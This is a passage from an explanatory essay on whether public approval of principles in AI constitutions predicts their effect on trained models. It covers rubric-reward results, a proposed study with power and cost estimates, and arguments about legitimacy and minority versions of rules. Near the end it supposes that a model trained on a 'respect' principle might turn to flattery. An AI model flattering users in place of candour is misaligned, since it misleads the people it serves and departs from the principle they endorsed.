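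Bansal and colleagues also measured, before training, how often a reward distinguished between eight rewrites of the same question. A pass-or-fail reward did so for only 6.5% of questions, and a graded measure of search success did so for 41.4%. Adding the rubric raised the second figure slightly, to about 44%, but only the reward with the rubric improved the top three results. This test can rule out a principle that almost never prefers one response to another, but it can't show whether a principle's preferences are good.

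Training a model on the criteria that evaluators will use at the end may not give the best results. Mei and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with rubrics from six sources, including the benchmarks' own criteria, which did not produce the best score on any of six tests. But only one of those tests, ResearchQA, was also a source of the benchmark criteria. On it, the model scored 73.2 when trained with those criteria and 73.7 when trained with rubrics by GPT-5, a half-point gap that could easily be chance. The result is therefore better evidence that a benchmark's criteria don't help with other tasks than that they fail on that benchmark.

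In the same experiment, criteria that looked more precise did not always lead to better results. Numerical thresholds appeared in 96.4% of GPT-5's rubrics but only 3.8% of the first set the small model wrote for itself. GPT-5's rubrics led to better results on all three research tasks, while the small model's own rubrics led to better results on all three tests of expert knowledge and reasoning. Many readers would have preferred GPT-5's rubrics for both kinds of task because they were more precise.

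Each of these rubrics applies to a single request, but a principle in a constitution has to work for thousands. The closest evidence on single principles comes from C3AI and is less encouraging. The human rights principle did well on response pairs about harm, but the trained model lost most comparisons judged by that principle.

### The missing study

Nobody has measured approval, judging agreement and trained effect for the same set of principles. Existing results can't be combined to fill the gap, because studies use different models, benchmarks and training methods (Shan and Shao, 2026, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*). *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) planted known defects in expert-written rubrics and identified them from measurements of the text. It names training on the clean and damaged versions as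 the obvious next experiment.

A study could start with 100 principles, including many that the public dislikes. Testing only popular principles would weaken the correlation between approval and effect, because their approval scores differ less. If the correlation is 0.3 across all the principles, it falls to about 0.19 among the more popular half.

Several hundred people would rate each principle without seeing any responses. The researchers would then measure each principle's judging agreement. Finally, they would train two small models on a fixed constitution, one with the principle added and one without. People who had endorsed the principle would compare the two models' responses to new prompts without knowing which model wrote which. The win rate of the model trained with the principle would be the principle's trained effect, since it shows whether supporters got what they wanted.

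How many principles are enough depends on how precisely the researchers want to know the correlation. The usual method converts a correlation r into a quantity z whose error is easier to calculate:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(number of principles − 3)

For r = 0.3, z is 0.310. With 30 principles the standard error is 0.192, and with 100 it is 0.102. Converting back gives these ranges:

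| Number of principles | 95% interval around a measured correlation of 0.3 | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −0.07 to 0.60 | 36% |
| 100 | 0.11 to 0.47 | 86% |

With 30 principles, the researchers couldn't tell whether approval is useless or a fairly good guide. With 100, they could probably show that approval has some value, but they would still struggle to show that another test is better. If judging agreement had a correlation of 0.5 with trained effect and 0.3 with approval, they would need a little over 200 principles for an 80% chance of showing that judging agreement predicts the effect better than approval does.

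Randomness in training makes the correlation look weaker than it is. If two runs with the same principle differ as much as the true effects of different principles do, a single run per principle would make a correlation of 0.3 look like 0.21. Averaging three runs per principle, each with a different random seed, would raise this to 0.26. With a fixed budget, adding principles improves the estimate more than adding seeds, but the researchers need at least two seeds for some principles to measure the noise.

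Three runs for each of 100 principles would cost about $3,600 in judge fees at *Autorubric*'s price, plus the cost of computing and of some runs without an added principle. The human comparisons would cost much more. Even 200 comparisons for each of the 300 models would total 60,000, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points for each model's win rate. Researchers could save money by using AI judges from several families for most comparisons and people for a random sample, as long as the two agreed.

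Such a study should also include several wordings of some principles, because approval may predict which subjects matter but not which phrasing works. Four wordings of each of 25 subjects would give 100 texts but only 25 subjects, so the estimate of how well approval predicts effects across subjects would be even less precise than with 30 unrelated principles.

### Other reasons to ask for approval

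Even if the study found no correlation, there would still be good reasons to ask people whether they approve of a principle. Someone who reads a constitution can object to a rule that puts a company's interests above users', or to the absence of any rule on privacy. These objections don't depend on predicting what training will do, because a developer shouldn't aim for some things even if training would fail to produce them.

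Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, make this case for publicly funded national models, with Denmark as their example. Training on people's ratings leaves a model's values unstated, whereas people can read, quote and dispute a constitution. Drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, they argue that a norm is legitimate only if everyone it affects could agree to it in free and reasoned discussion. An unpublished norm can't meet this condition, however well the model behaves.

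They propose that the constitution record a minority version of a rule beside the main one, with its supporters and their reasons, if a dispute persists after informed discussion and reflects real differences between groups. A principle on respect could then include a note that some voters meant warmth and others candour. Developers would know about the conflict before training and could test the model against both meanings.

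Beltoft and colleagues set aside whether training can make a model follow the text, and leave repeated training runs to future work. This matters for their argument because people who consent to a principle have not consented to whatever training with it produces, such as flattery when they approved respect. Beltoft and colleagues warn against "participation washing", in which the people in charge invite the public's views and then ignore them. A developer could do much the same by adopting the public's text in full and never checking whether the model follows it.

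A published text at least lets others check the model's behaviour against it. Journalists, regulators and users can quote a rule, show a response that breaks it and ask the developer to explain. They could do this even if approval had predicted nothing, and any gap between text and behaviour would give them more to ask about. But the public needs some power to make the developer respond. Beltoft and colleagues simulated a committee that decides which public proposals to adopt. When developers held three-quarters of the seats, the committee resisted even a population made up entirely of people with bad intentions. However, the simulation assumed that the developers were honest, and with that many seats they could also outvote everyone else.
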